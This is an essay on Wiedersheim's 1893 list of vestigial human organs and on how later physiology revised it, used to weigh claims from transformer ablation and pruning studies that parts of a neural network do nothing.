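# Wiedersheim's List of Vestigial Human Organs and Claims That Part of a Neural Network Does Nothing

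## Wiedersheim's list, and what it would mean for part of a neural network to do nothing

A vestigial organ is a body part that evolution has reduced from an earlier form and that no longer serves its original function. The human coccyx, for example, is the remnant of a tail. The German anatomist Robert Wiedersheim compiled the best-known catalogue of such parts in the human body in *The Structure of Man* (second German edition 1893, English translation 1895). He listed 86 of the entries under the heading "wholly or in part functionless". Physiologists later found that some of these parts have important functions, and people now commonly cite the list as a warning against saying that a part of a living thing does nothing.

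Researchers who study artificial neural networks now make similar claims. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. An automatic training procedure sets those values, so no engineer decides what each part of the finished network is for. Researchers have to examine the network to find out, much as an anatomist examines a body. Some report that a given part is inert, meaning that it makes no difference, or almost none, to what the network does. Should the fate of the vestigial-organ list make us doubt these reports?

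Competent anatomists said that certain organs had no function, and some of those organs turned out to have one. One could argue that when competent researchers say part of a network has no function, there is a fair chance that they are wrong too. Creationists have made a similar argument about genes. They argued that because organs once listed as vestigial have functions, the tens of thousands of inactivated gene copies in human cells will prove to have functions as well. VoF, a Swedish association for public education in science, describes this argument in *Granskning av kreationisters förnekanden av rudimentära organ* ("Examination of creationists' denials of vestigial organs") and rejects the analogy. Whether an argument of this kind works for networks depends partly on what the anatomists claimed and on what grounds, and the popular versions of the story are a poor guide to either.

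### What Wiedersheim listed

Wiedersheim was professor of anatomy at Freiburg. He first published the book in 1887 as a short academic treatise without pictures, then enlarged it for a wider readership. The zoologist G. B. Howes edited the English translation and put his own important additions in square brackets.

Fossils of early humans were scarce, so Wiedersheim looked for evidence of human ancestry in living bodies. He pointed to parts that "remain inexplicable by the doctrine of special creation" but make sense if humans descend from animals in which the same parts were larger or did more. Charles Darwin had already used several of them, including the ear muscles and the appendix, in *The Descent of Man*.

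An organ can serve that purpose if it does less than it once did, even if it is still useful. In his introduction, Wiedersheim defined vestigial organs as those "formerly of greater physiological significance than at present". Near the end of the book he narrowed the definition, writing that the word applies, as a rule, only to organs that "have lost their original physiological significance", whereas a merely "retrogressive" organ may still work to a limited extent. Neither definition implies that a vestigial organ does nothing, since an organ that has lost its original function may have taken on another. The thyroid gland, in the neck, is the clearest example. Wiedersheim wrote that the way it arises in the embryo justifies classing it as vestigial, and said on the same page that it was of great service to bodily and mental health.

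Wiedersheim's famous list is in a summary after the main text, where he grouped the organs he had discussed according to their physiological condition. One part covers organs that are becoming better adapted, such as the muscles of the thumb. The other covers organs with "Retrogressive Characters", which he divided into four classes.

| Class | Wiedersheim's description | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
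| A | Reduced, but "still performing clearly recognisable Functions" | 16 | Eleventh and twelfth ribs, little toe, caecum (the pouch at the start of the large intestine) |
| B | "wholly or in part functionless" | 86 | Coccyx, appendix, wisdom teeth, ear muscles, pineal gland, pituitary body |
| C | Changed in function, "though this cannot in all cases be proved" | 6 | Thyroid, thymus, adrenal glands |
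| D | Shifted in position | 22 | Eyes, heart, testes and ovaries |

The 86 are the entries of class B alone. Wiedersheim described even these as functionless "wholly or in part", and he did not mark which were wholly functionless and which only partly so. He added that some appear only in the embryo and others only in certain people.

Wiedersheim's list of 86 organs includes structures that most adults don't have. Several exist only in the embryo, such as the coat of fine hair that covers it before birth. Others are occasional variations, such as a thirteenth pair of ribs or a fourth molar. The list includes two muscles, the plantaris in the calf and the palmaris longus in the forearm, only "when completely tendinous", that is, when tendon has replaced the muscle tissue. Wiedersheim observed that in many people these muscles are well enough developed to work. In others they are missing. He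 quoted with approval the American palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn, who had called such muscles "mere pensioners of the body". A few entries are also marked as uncertain. One bone of the skull has a question mark after it, and Howes inserted the word "doubtful" after a groove in the surface of the brain.

Wiedersheim put the thymus, the thyroid and the adrenal glands in class C, for organs with a changed function, though popular accounts often say he declared them useless. He admitted that nobody knew much about the adrenals, which sit above the kidneys. He thought they were more likely than not in decline, because they are so large in the embryo. But he also noted, correctly, that "their rich blood-supply indicates some important physiological function performed throughout life".

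The pituitary body, a small gland under the brain, is a more awkward case. Wiedersheim entered the whole organ in class B and its anterior lobe again in class C. The coccygeal gland, a tiny body beneath the tip of the coccyx, also appears in both. Perhaps he meant "in part functionless" to cover an organ in which one lobe had acquired a new function. That would explain the pituitary entries, but it hardly explains those for the coccygeal gland, which he listed whole both times. He conceded that the arrangement was "not altogether a natural one" and said that he had only wanted to give a classified survey of the book's contents. His discussion of each organ in the main text is therefore a better guide to what he thought and why than a place in class B, which should not be taken as a considered judgment.

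### The evidence for the appendix, and for some other entries

The appendix is a narrow tube, closed at its far end, that hangs from the caecum. Wiedersheim wrote more about it than about most other organs of the gut.

He began with the size of the appendix, which averaged about 8.5 cm in length but might measure as little as 2 cm or as much as 23. Its width, position and the folds of membrane around its opening also varied. He took all this as a sign of decline and concluded that the human gut had once been longer. He printed a drawing of a kangaroo's caecum and appendix for comparison. He also reported that the appendix is about a tenth as long as the large intestine in the embryo but only about a twentieth as long in the adult. He said this was unsurprising because the organ was degenerating. He was already assuming the decline, so the measurement can hardly count as separate evidence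 for it.

His most striking figures came from the pathologist Hugo Ribbert, who had examined appendices at different ages to see whether the channel inside was still open. Ribbert found it partly or wholly closed in 25 per cent of cases. It was never closed in newborns, but closure became steadily more common with age, rising from 4 per cent in the first ten years of life to 25 per cent among people in their thirties and more than half of those past sixty. Complete closure was rare and did not occur before the age of thirty. Short appendices were closed more often than long ones, though Wiedersheim admitted that the relation was somewhat irregular. The figures excluded cases that looked like the result of disease, so they were supposed to show a normal process of withering.

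These careful observations support the claim that the appendix is reduced and variable in form, but they do not test whether it does anything. Testing that would require comparing people or animals that have a working appendix with otherwise similar ones that lack it. Ribbert's figures nearly allowed such a comparison, because some of the people had closed appendices and others had open ones, but Wiedersheim did not report whether the two groups differed in health. Even if he had, the comparison would have been rough, because the people with closed appendices were generally older.

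Withering with age also doesn't show that an organ is functionless. Wiedersheim's own book contains a counterexample in the thymus, a gland behind the breastbone. He wrote that it reaches its highest development towards the end of the second year of life and then usually shrinks, until only remnants are left in very old people. The thymus declines more regularly than the appendix, but he still put it in class C.

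He was no more consistent about blood supply. He suspected that the adrenals did something important because their blood supply is rich, and he remarked that the thyroid receives more blood than the brain does. He also described the pineal gland, a cone-shaped body deep in the brain, as "remarkable for its rich vascularity", meaning its wealth of blood vessels, but he still put it in class B. Comparative anatomy seems to have decided the matter. In some lizard-like reptiles, an outgrowth beside the stalk of the gland has a part like a lens and another like a retina, and Wiedersheim concluded that it had once been an eye. This is good evidence about the organ's history, but it doesn't show what the human gland does now, and he offered no experiment to find out.

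Wiedersheim had less evidence for some entries. Small bundles of muscle sometimes run between the windpipe and the gullet. He wrote that their significance was undetermined, but that their inconstancy, variability and feeble development suggested that humans were gradually losing them. He put them in class B too, so for this entry it was enough that the part had no known function and looked feeble.

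Wiedersheim knew of better methods. In his account of the thyroid, he cited experiments in which physiologists had removed the gland from animals. The animals suffered muscular twitching, convulsions, and disturbances of swallowing, circulation and breathing. He inferred that the thyroid plays some important part in relation to the central nervous system, though very little was known about how, and he let this evidence outweigh what the embryo suggested. He mentions no such experiment in his pages on the appendix, the pineal and the pituitary. This lack of removal experiments is the feature of the list most relevant to neural networks, because a researcher can easily remove part of a network.

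### How 86 became 180

Later writers often say that Wiedersheim listed 180 vestigial organs. The figure appears in the records of the Scopes trial of July 1925, in which Tennessee prosecuted a schoolteacher, John Scopes, for teaching human evolution. In a statement for the defence, the zoologist Horatio Newman wrote that, according to Wiedersheim, humans have "no less than 180 vestigial structures", enough to make a man "a veritable walking museum of antiquities".

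Nobody had much occasion to check the figure, because it was in a written statement and so escaped cross-examination. According to the trial transcript, published as *World's Most Famous Court Trial*, the lawyers argued on 20 July, with the jury out of the room, over how the defence might put its expert evidence on record for a higher court. The judge had ruled that the prosecution could cross-examine any expert who took the stand, but that the defence could file written statements.

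About five years later the number reached a much larger public through *The science of life*, a popular survey of biology by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. They wrote that "the celebrated German anatomist" had enumerated "no less than one hundred and eighty" vestigial organs, and explained "vestigial" as "wholly or almost useless to us". They headed the passage "Man's Body: a Museum of Evolution". They may have read Newman, who also used the museum comparison and the phrase "no less than", or they and Newman may have read the same earlier book, but this is only a suspicion, since the comparison is an obvious one.

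The number had changed since 1895, but the change in description mattered more. An organ that is "in part functionless" may have lost one function and kept another, while an "almost useless" organ does almost nothing. Once readers understood the list in the second way, every discovery of a use for one of its organs seemed to refute Wiedersheim, even if the discovery easily fit his own definition of "vestigial".

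The larger figure also suited people who wanted to show how far the claim had collapsed. In 1999 Jonathan Sarfati wrote in the magazine *Creation* that a nineteenth-century claim of hundreds of vestigial structures had shrunk to a handful of doubtful examples, and he gave Wiedersheim's total as 180 in his references. VoF checked the English edition and counted 86 points, some of which cover several structures.

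Nobody seems to have traced the figure of 180 to a definite source. The four classes add up to only 130. Counting separate structures in class B would give a total well above 86, because one entry alone names six small parts of the brain, but the result depends on how finely one divides the entries. A more plausible candidate is another list that Wiedersheim gave a few pages after his summary, of "organs and topics" arranged by bodily system, which has about 170 entries. It includes the projecting human nose and the muscles of the thumb, which he regarded as advancing, so anyone who took it for a list of vestigial organs misread it.

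The remaining possibility is that the number 180 came from Wiedersheim himself. According to its title page, the third German edition of his book, *Der Bau des Menschen als Zeugnis für seine Vergangenheit* (1902), was completely revised and greatly enlarged. If the list grew along with the book, it may have reached 180. In that case Newman reported the number correctly, and the usual story, that popular writers inflated a list of 86, is wrong. Counting the entries in the 1902 list would largely settle the question.

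### The parts of a transformer

Most current claims about inert parts concern the transformer, the type of neural network used for today's language models. A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. Here, "component" means any part of the network that a claim is about, from a single number to a whole layer.

The smallest components are the weights. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one part of the network affects another. A large model has many billions of them. Training adjusts the weights, and afterwards they normally stay fixed while people use the model.

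For each token in the text, the model holds a list of several thousand numbers, a vector, which it updates as the computation proceeds. At the start this vector depends on the token alone, or on the token and its position. The model then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. The vector at any stage is therefore a running sum of everything that the earlier layers have contributed. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. If x stands for the vector that enters a layer, a common arrangement is

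y = x + attention(norm(x))

z = y + feedforward(norm(y))

and z then enters the next layer.

The attention step moves information between tokens. It consists of attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head scores that token and each earlier one, then converts the scores into proportions that add up to one. It mixes information from those positions in those proportions and adds the result to the running sum. In the sentence "Anna lost her keys because she was tired", a head processing "she" might draw mostly on "Anna" and so add information about Anna at that position.

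The feed-forward step processes each token separately, and its units are the neurons. In the simplest version, a neuron multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the products. If the total is positive, the neuron outputs it, and researchers say that the neuron has activated. Otherwise it outputs zero. A further set of weights determines what the neuron's output adds to the running sum. Many newer models follow the same general scheme but use smoother or more elaborate rules. A circuit is a set of heads, neurons and weights that together carry out an identifiable computation.

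Layers add to the sum rather than replace it, so a researcher can remove a head or even an entire layer and the rest of the network will still run, using a vector that lacks that contribution. It is seldom this easy to remove part of a body and keep the rest working.

The "norm" in the two formulas is the normalisation step, which rescales the vector to a standard size before each attention or feed-forward step. This makes it harder to isolate one component's contribution, because removing a component can change the effect of all the others, even where there is no direct connection between them. Suppose the vector has only two numbers, one component has added (3, 0) and another (0, 4), and normalisation divides by the length of the sum. The sum is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the next step receives (0.6, 0.8). Without the second component, the sum is (3, 0) and the next step receives (1,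 0). The first component still adds (3, 0), but its contribution to what the next step receives has risen from 0.6 to 1.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more, uses it to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities.

### Loss, ablation and pruning

Claiming that a component makes no difference requires a measure of difference. The usual one is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts real text. For a single token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero when p is 1, about 0.69 when p is one half, and about 1.39 when p is one quarter. Researchers average the loss over many tokens, and training consists largely of adjusting the weights to lower that average.

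Ablation means removing a component's contribution to see what changes. The researcher runs the model on the same text with and without that contribution and compares the results. If L is the intact model's average loss and L′ is the average loss after ablation, the component's effect is L′ − L. When researchers call a component inert, it is typically because this effect is close to zero.

The average loss can hide a component's effect on rare tokens. If removing a component raises the loss by 5, but only on one token in 100,000, the average rises by just 0.00005, and someone looking at the average would probably miss it. So a researcher may prefer another measure, such as the number of questions of a certain kind that the model answers correctly.

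"Removal" can also mean several things. A researcher may set the component's output to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value on some other text, and this choice can determine whether the component appears to do nothing. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 whatever the input. Setting its output to zero may well do damage, because the later layers developed during training with that constant 3 in the sum. Setting it to its average changes nothing, since the average is 3. The neuron carries no information about the text, yet the model may depend on it. Both results are correct, but if researchers write only "we ablated the neuron", readers can't tell which result they obtained.

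Pruning permanently deletes components judged unimportant, usually to make a model smaller or cheaper to run. The judgement may rest on ablation, but often rests on something quicker. One common method deletes the weights closest to zero. This is roughly the kind of evidence Wiedersheim had for the appendix, which was small and so probably did little. Ablation is closer to the thyroid experiments. People often train a model further after pruning it, which lets the remaining weights adjust. If the retrained model performs as well as the original, this shows that the network can adapt to losing the deleted parts, but not that those parts contributed nothing before.

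Finally, a dead neuron is one that never activated on the data a researcher examined. The simple kind of neuron described above outputs zero when it is inactive, so the researcher can tell without an ablation that setting its output to zero would change nothing on those data. On other text the neuron might activate, and its effect would then depend on weights whose influence nobody has yet observed.

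## What later research found about the organs on the list

In the century after Wiedersheim's book, physiologists and surgeons removed the appendix, the pineal and the pituitary, along with several of the muscles and bones he had listed. A few organs proved essential to life, and many others still have no known use.

### The hormone glands

The pituitary, adrenals, thyroid and pineal release hormones, chemicals that travel in the blood and change how other organs work. Physiologists were only beginning to form this idea in 1893. These glands have no ducts, so an anatomist who cut one open could not see where its product went.

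The pituitary is the clearest mistake in class B, the group that supplied the famous 86. Wiedersheim called it an "enigmatical structure" and thought it was a remnant of the mouth of some early ancestor of the vertebrates. For some time afterwards nobody had good evidence about its function, because surgeons who tried to remove it through the skull tended to damage the brain just above. In the 1920s the American anatomist Philip Smith found a way to remove a rat's pituitary from below, through the neck. Without it, young rats stopped growing, and the thyroid, the outer part of the adrenals and the sex organs shrank. Daily implants of fresh pituitary tissue reversed much of the damage. When Smith injured the nearby part of the brain in other rats and left the pituitary alone, they became very fat, a symptom that some earlier researchers had blamed on loss of the gland.

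In 1855, long before Wiedersheim wrote, the London physician Thomas Addison described patients who grew weak and died, and whose adrenals turned out to be diseased. A year later Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard removed both adrenals from animals, which usually died within a day or so. Other physiologists objected that the surgery itself might have killed them. Wiedersheim's two short paragraphs on the adrenals mention neither man. In 1894 George Oliver and Edward Schäfer showed that an extract of the glands sharply raises blood pressure, and around 1930 other researchers kept cats without adrenals alive on an extract of the outer layer. That layer makes cortisol and other hormones the body cannot do without. Wiedersheim had put the adrenals in class C, for organs with a changed function, and his guess about them, based on their blood supply, was a good one.

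He was also right that the thyroid matters, but he partly misread the experiments. Physiologists later traced the animals' twitching and convulsions largely to the loss of the parathyroids, tiny glands on or inside the thyroid that control the level of calcium in the blood. Surgeons had been removing these glands along with the thyroid. Losing the thyroid alone causes a slower illness, with sluggishness and sensitivity to cold, and in children it stunts growth and mental development. In 1891 the British physician George Murray treated a patient with an extract of sheep's thyroid, and she lived for another 28 years. Researchers who remove an organ to learn its function can therefore miss what it does or credit it with the work of a neighbouring organ.

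The pineal gland's function took the longest to discover. In 1958 the dermatologist Aaron Lerner and his colleagues isolated the hormone melatonin from the pineal glands of cattle while looking for a substance that lightens frog skin. The gland releases melatonin at night, and in many animals the hormone helps to time daily or seasonal changes. But people whose pineal gland is removed because of a tumour survive without most of their nightly melatonin, and the effects on their sleep are often mild.

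Wiedersheim was roughly right about the pineal's history. In some fish and reptiles, cells in the pineal region still detect light directly. In mammals they no longer do, and the gland receives information about light from the eyes through nerves. The human pineal still has a function, but it has lost its original one, so it fits his definition of a vestigial organ quite well.

### The thymus

Wiedersheim said the function of the thymus was difficult to explain, but he did not call the organ useless. His English editor, Howes, added a note praising the zoologist John Beard's "brilliant suggestion" that the thymus in fishes might protect the gills with cells that swallow harmful matter. The belief that the thymus does nothing comes more from immunologists of the 1950s than from Wiedersheim.

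*Revisiting Thymus Function* (Miller, 2014) recounts why researchers doubted that the thymus had a role in immunity. Lymphocytes are white blood cells that recognise and attack foreign material. When researchers transferred lymphocytes from the spleen or lymph nodes into another animal, the cells could start an immune reaction, but lymphocytes from the thymus were generally poor at this. Researchers also found none of the antibody-producing cells in the thymus that were prominent in the spleen. Above all, adult mice seemed to manage well without a thymus. One group that studied rabbits without a thymus concluded that the gland "does not participate in the control of the immune response".

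This case should most worry anyone who removes part of a neural network and sees no change, because researchers had removed the organ, looked for the right kind of effect and found nothing.

Jacques Miller overturned this view without looking for an immune function. In the late 1950s he was a doctoral student in London, studying a leukaemia that begins in the thymus of mice. A virus causes the disease, but in the strains he used, it did so only if injected just after birth. Miller suspected that the virus could multiply only in a newborn's thymus. To test this, he removed the thymus from newborn mice and then gave some of them the virus. The mice grew well at first, but after weaning many wasted away and died, whether or not they had received the virus.

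The sick mice had few lymphocytes, and their livers showed signs of infection. Miller grafted skin from rats and other strains of mice onto mice without a thymus. Normal mice reject such grafts, but these mice did not, even when he grafted the skin before they began to waste away. Mice given a thymus from their own strain developed normal immunity. Those given one from a different strain accepted skin from that strain but could reject other foreign skin. Miller concluded that the thymus produces the lymphocytes now called T cells and removes those that would attack the tissues they meet while developing.

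Miller published the first results in 1961, and many colleagues doubted his explanation. At a meeting that year, another scientist reported that a colleague had removed the thymus from day-old mice, and that these mice were healthy and still rejected skin grafts. In 1963 Peter Medawar, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on immunity, still called the presence of lymphocytes in the thymus "an evolutionary accident of no very great significance". Critics also pointed out that Miller kept his animals in converted horse stables, where they might have caught so many infections that any operation would have ruined their immunity.

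Miller answered this last objection in 1963 by repeating the operation in the United States on mice in germ-free tanks. *The early work on the discovery of the function of the thymus* (Miller, 2019) reports that none of them fell ill and none rejected the foreign skin. Losing the thymus had disabled an important part of their immune system, but they looked healthy because nothing in the tank could infect them. Someone who judged them only by weight and survival would have concluded that the thymus did nothing.

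Removing the thymus from adults had little visible effect because by adulthood it has already supplied the body with lymphocytes, many of them long-lived. Miller reasoned that an adult might still need the organ to replace lymphocytes after a heavy loss. He removed it from adult mice and then used radiation to destroy the rest of their lymphoid system. Irradiated mice recovered their immunity only if they still had a thymus. Adult mice that lost the thymus but were not irradiated showed no immediate defect, although Miller notes that their lymphocyte numbers fell somewhat several months later.

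Age also matters in people, though the pattern is less clear. Newborns who lack a thymus because of a genetic defect die in the first years of life unless doctors treat them, according to *The thymus road to a T cell*. But surgeons often remove a baby's thymus to reach the heart, and most of these children do not develop such severe immune problems. *Efforts of the human immune system* reports changes in their T cells but no clinically relevant immune deficiency. Human babies have already formed many T cells by birth, which probably protects them, but the protection may not last. *Risk factors for posttransplant lymphoproliferative disorder (PTLD) in pediatric heart recipients* cites more recent reports of infections, autoimmune disease and cancer after early removal. It adds that T cells which have not yet met their target live for five to ten years, so harm may take years to appear.

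### Does an adult need a thymus?

In 2023 Kooshesh and colleagues reopened this question with a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared adults who had lost the thymus in an operation with adults who had had similar heart or chest surgery and kept it. The main comparison used the 1,146 patients without a thymus, out of 1,420, who had a demographically matched control. Five years after surgery, 8.1 per cent of the patients without a thymus had died, against 2.8 per cent of the controls, and 7.4 per cent had developed cancer, against 3.7 per cent. Autoimmune disease was about equally common in the two groups, except when the researchers left out everyone who had had an infection, cancer or autoimmune disease before the operation. The rates were then 12.3 per cent in patients without a thymus and 7.9 per cent in controls.

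The researchers also examined blood from 22 patients without a thymus and 19 controls, on average 14 years after surgery. A developing T cell cuts out a small ring of DNA as it builds the receptor it will use to recognise its target. The cell does not copy this ring when it divides, so a high count of rings means that many of the T cells are new. Patients without a thymus had roughly a third as many rings as the controls. The adult thymus apparently still makes T cells, but it is harder to show whether having fewer new ones makes people ill.

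David Scadden, the study's senior author, said that the thymus is "absolutely required for health" (Massachusetts General Hospital, 2023). The study can't support so strong a claim, because patients were not randomly assigned to lose the thymus. Surgeons remove it for reasons, such as a tumour or the muscle disease myasthenia gravis, that may themselves affect survival. *Deep dive into the NEJM study suggesting health consequences after thymectomy* (Detterbeck and Kaminski, 2024) questioned the choice of controls, the matching and when the differences appeared. The timing does seem odd, because if the harm comes from slowly running short of new T cells, one would expect much of it to appear after more than five years. Detterbeck and Kaminski also noted that the patients who gave blood were few and unmatched, but accepted that these patients showed signs of weaker immune function.

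Other researchers have not found the same pattern. *Measuring thymic output across the human lifespan* reports that a Finnish group could not reproduce the higher mortality in registry data. According to Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controversies and consensus on immune function and long-term health risks*, the Finnish study compared patients whose thymus had been removed with patients who had had general surgery such as hernia repair, and both died at about the same rate (a ratio of 0.93, a difference that chance could easily explain). Zhao and colleagues also describe an American study of more than 2,400 people who had surgery for a localised tumour of the thymus. Their five-year survival, 92 to 93 per cent, matched that of the general population. In French records of 3,611 people with thymic cancers, those who had surgery later developed fewer cancers elsewhere than those who did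 not.

These last two studies concern a diseased thymus, and the benefit of removing a diseased organ may hide any harm. Patients fit enough for surgery also tend to be healthier already. *Survival and autoimmune risks post-thymectomy* (Tsirkin, Khateb and colleagues, 2025) reports no deaths among 41 myasthenia patients whose thymus was removed, but 14 deaths among 101 patients of similar age and sex who kept theirs. Keeping the thymus is unlikely to have caused those deaths. Among people without myasthenia at the same hospital, 9 of 65 died after thymus removal and 8 of 72 after other chest surgery, which is no clear difference.

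Bernatz, Prudente and colleagues (2026), in *Thymic health consequences in adults*, avoided the problem of surgery by studying people who still had the organ. They trained a program to score the condition of the thymus on chest scans and applied it to 27,612 adults, of whom 25,031 were current or former heavy smokers in an American trial of lung-cancer screening. In that group, 13.4 per cent of people with scores in the top quarter died within twelve years, against 25.5 per cent of those in the bottom quarter. After adjustment for age, sex, smoking and many existing diseases, people in the top quarter still had about a 23 per cent lower risk of death. In the smaller second group, the link between thymus score and overall mortality was no longer statistically significant after adjustment.

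Bernatz and colleagues say that their design cannot establish cause. A thymus in poor condition may make people ill, or illness may damage the thymus. Doctors once overlooked the second possibility. Miller relates that early in the twentieth century, doctors found small thymuses in autopsies of infants who had died of illnesses such as diphtheria. The stress of illness had shrunk the organ, but the doctors thought the small size was normal. When a healthy baby died under anaesthetic, they blamed its "large" thymus. Some used radiation to shrink the thymus in living children, a number of whom later developed thyroid cancer.

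The function of the thymus in early life is well established, but its importance to adult health is still an open question. Zhao and colleagues advise surgeons to stop removing a healthy thymus merely because it is in the way, which seems a sensible precaution even on the present evidence.

### The appendix, the coccyx and the ear muscles

For these three the question is whether a part that plainly does something does enough to matter.

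The wall of the appendix is rich in immune tissue, and films of bacteria line its inner surface. In 2007 Randal Bollinger and colleagues at Duke University proposed that the appendix serves as a refuge for useful gut bacteria. It is a narrow tube with a closed end, so it lies out of the main flow. Bacteria that remain there could repopulate the colon after severe diarrhoea flushes it out. This explains the organ's shape and position rather well, but the evidence was mainly anatomical, like much of Wiedersheim's. Bollinger's group did not show that people with an appendix recover faster than people without one.

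Comparative studies give the idea some indirect support. Heather Smith and colleagues mapped the appendix onto the family tree of several hundred mammals and concluded that it had evolved separately more than thirty times and had rarely been lost. A useless organ would be unlikely to have such a history. They also found no tendency for species with a smaller caecum to have a larger appendix, a pattern one might expect if the appendix were simply the shrunken end of a once larger caecum. This counts against Wiedersheim's account of how the human appendix arose. It is weaker evidence about what the human appendix does now, since an organ may be useful in a rabbit or a wombat but not in a person.

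Appendix removal is very common, and most patients notice no lasting effect. A better test of the refuge hypothesis is infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics have killed the normal gut bacteria. In 2011, American doctors found that the infection came back more often in patients without an appendix. Other hospital studies found no such difference. All of these studies used past records, and people who have had appendicitis may differ from others in other ways too.

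The clearest evidence that the human appendix makes a difference comes from a randomised trial published in 2025. Surgeons removed the appendix from people with ulcerative colitis, an inflammation of the colon, while the disease was in remission. Within a year 36 per cent of them relapsed, against 56 per cent of patients who had drug treatment alone. The appendix therefore had an effect, at least in these patients, and it was a harmful one.

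The coccyx no longer forms part of a tail, but several muscles and ligaments of the pelvic floor attach to it, as does part of the large muscle of the buttock. It also bears some weight when a person leans back in a seat. Surgeons sometimes remove it to relieve chronic pain. Many patients improve and few report serious loss of function, though their coccyx was already giving them trouble. "In part functionless" is therefore a fair description of the coccyx, though it would be wrong to call it wholly functionless.

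Wiedersheim wrote that most people cannot move the muscles around the ear at all. In 2025 Andreas Schröer and colleagues at Saarland University in Germany attached electrodes to these muscles in 20 people with normal hearing, who tried to follow an audiobook while other voices distracted them. The muscle above the ear became more active when the task was hardest, and the muscle behind the ear responded more when the sound came from behind. So the brain still sends these muscles signals that would have helped an ancestor turn its ears. The researchers had no evidence that this activity helped the listener, and they thought any movement would be too small to improve hearing. The recordings therefore do little to refute Wiedersheim and, if anything, support his view that the muscles were useful to our ancestors.

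### Parts for which nobody has found much use

Of the organs on the list, the palmaris longus, a thin forearm muscle, comes closest to providing a natural experiment, because some people have it and others don't. Wiedersheim reported that it was missing on one or both sides in about one body in ten. Modern surveys often put the figure at around 14 per cent, but it varies widely between populations. People without the muscle grip about as strongly as people with it, although some researchers have found that one thumb movement is slightly stronger in people who have it. Surgeons regularly take its tendon to repair other parts of the body.

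Surgeons use the tendon of the plantaris, a muscle in the calf, for grafts, as they do the tendon of the palmaris. The plantaris contains many stretch sensors, and some anatomists have suggested that it helps the brain keep track of the leg's position. Nobody seems to have shown that people who lack it are worse off. Wiedersheim listed the palmaris and plantaris only in cases where the muscle has turned entirely into tendon, and in that form it cannot contract.

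Later research has strengthened Wiedersheim's case that the human vomeronasal organ, which he called Jacobson's organ, is vestigial. In many animals, this organ in the nose detects chemical signals. Wiedersheim reported that nobody had found nerves in the adult human version. Many adults have a small pit or tube where the organ would be, though anatomists still argue over how many. Anatomists have found no working sensory cells in it and no nerve connection to the brain. Genetic evidence, which Wiedersheim could not have had, also shows that key genes the organ depends on in other mammals no longer work in humans.

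Wiedersheim listed male nipples as vestigial. They are sensitive to touch, but men do not feed infants with them, and no one has found that men need them. Both sexes have nipples because they begin to form in the embryo before male and female bodies diverge. Darwin wondered whether males once helped to suckle the young, but there is little sign that they did. If they did not, male nipples have lost no earlier function and are not vestigial in Wiedersheim's sense, though he may have been right about their use.

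Several entries are remnants of embryonic structures. Women retain scraps of the ducts that develop into the passages for sperm in men, and men retain scraps of the ducts that become the womb in women. These remnants have no known function and occasionally form cysts or twist. Wiedersheim also listed the vessels that run through the middle of the eye before birth. He put them in class B even though he wrote that they play an important part in nourishing the embryo's eye before they degenerate.

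### The entries side by side

| Entry | Class | Evidence then | Evidence now | Was the entry overturned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pituitary | B (front lobe also in C) | Development in embryos | Controls growth and several other glands | Yes, if he meant that the whole gland was functionless |
| Pineal | B | Eye-like organ in reptiles | Releases melatonin at night | Yes as to function; no as to its origin |
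| Adrenals | C | Large in the embryo; rich blood supply | Essential to life | No; he suspected an important function |
| Thyroid | C | Development in embryos; removal experiments | Controls metabolism, growth and brain development | No; he misjudged some details |
| Thymus | C | Shrinks after early childhood | Produces T cells; importance in adults unsettled | No; the view of later immunologists was |
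| Appendix | B | Small, variable and often closed | Immune tissue; possible refuge for bacteria | Partly, and the matter is in dispute |
| Coccyx | B | Remnant of a tail | Anchors muscles and ligaments | Only if he meant "wholly" functionless |
| Ear muscles | B | Most people cannot move them | Active during difficult listening | Barely; no benefit shown |
| Palmaris longus and plantaris | B, when all tendon | Variable; sometimes missing | Little measurable loss without them | No |
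| Vomeronasal organ | B | No nerves found in adults | No working sensory cells; key genes broken | No; the case is now stronger |
| Male nipples | B | No use in feeding young | No known need for them | Not as to function; their supposed history is doubtful |
| Remnants of embryonic ducts | B | Leftovers of development | No known function | No |

### How researchers missed the functions

Researchers had tested the thymus at the wrong age. They removed it from adults, after it had made most of its T cells. An adult can live for years on the T cells made in youth. The vessels of the embryonic eye are a simpler example of the same problem, because only a trace of them remains in an adult.

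Removing a rat's pituitary damages its thyroid, adrenals, sex organs and bones but causes no obvious new defect in its head. A physiologist has to think of looking far from the pituitary to find the damage. Even then, there is little to see in the bones unless the rat is still young enough to grow.

Other effects of losing an organ appear only when the body is under stress. Miller's germ-free mice seemed well without a thymus because they met no infection, and his adult mice because they had no sudden need for new lymphocytes. People whose adrenals are failing may feel merely tired for months, then collapse during an infection or after an injury, when the body needs far more cortisol than they can make. The effect of removing a hamster's pineal depends on the season. In long days, a hamster without a pineal breeds much like any other. But when Roger Hoffman and Russel Reiter kept hamsters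 on one hour of light a day in 1965, as in an extreme winter, the testes of normal hamsters shrank and those of hamsters without a pineal did not.

A researcher could make any of these errors even after removing the organ competently and measuring the result accurately. The errors explain very little in Wiedersheim's own book, however, because he had no removal experiments on the pituitary or the pineal to misinterpret.

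### Why the history gives no rate of error

People who say that researchers have repeatedly overturned the list usually mention the thymus, thyroid, adrenals, pituitary, pineal and appendix. The first three were never among the list's 86 entries. Nobody appears to have checked every entry against present knowledge.

The well-known cases are famous because researchers changed their minds about them. When someone discovers what a gland does, textbooks include the discovery and popular writers retell it because the earlier mistake makes a good story. They don't write articles about the levator claviculae, a neck muscle that only 2 or 3 per cent of people have, still having no known use. Researchers also have more reason to study a gland in the brain than a groove in the skin above the coccyx. The familiar examples are therefore a poor sample, and the proportion of errors among them is not a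 reliable estimate for the whole list.

Accounts of Wiedersheim's mistakes rarely mention some of his errors, such as including the cremaster in Class B. This muscle has a clear function, since it draws the testes up towards the body in the cold.

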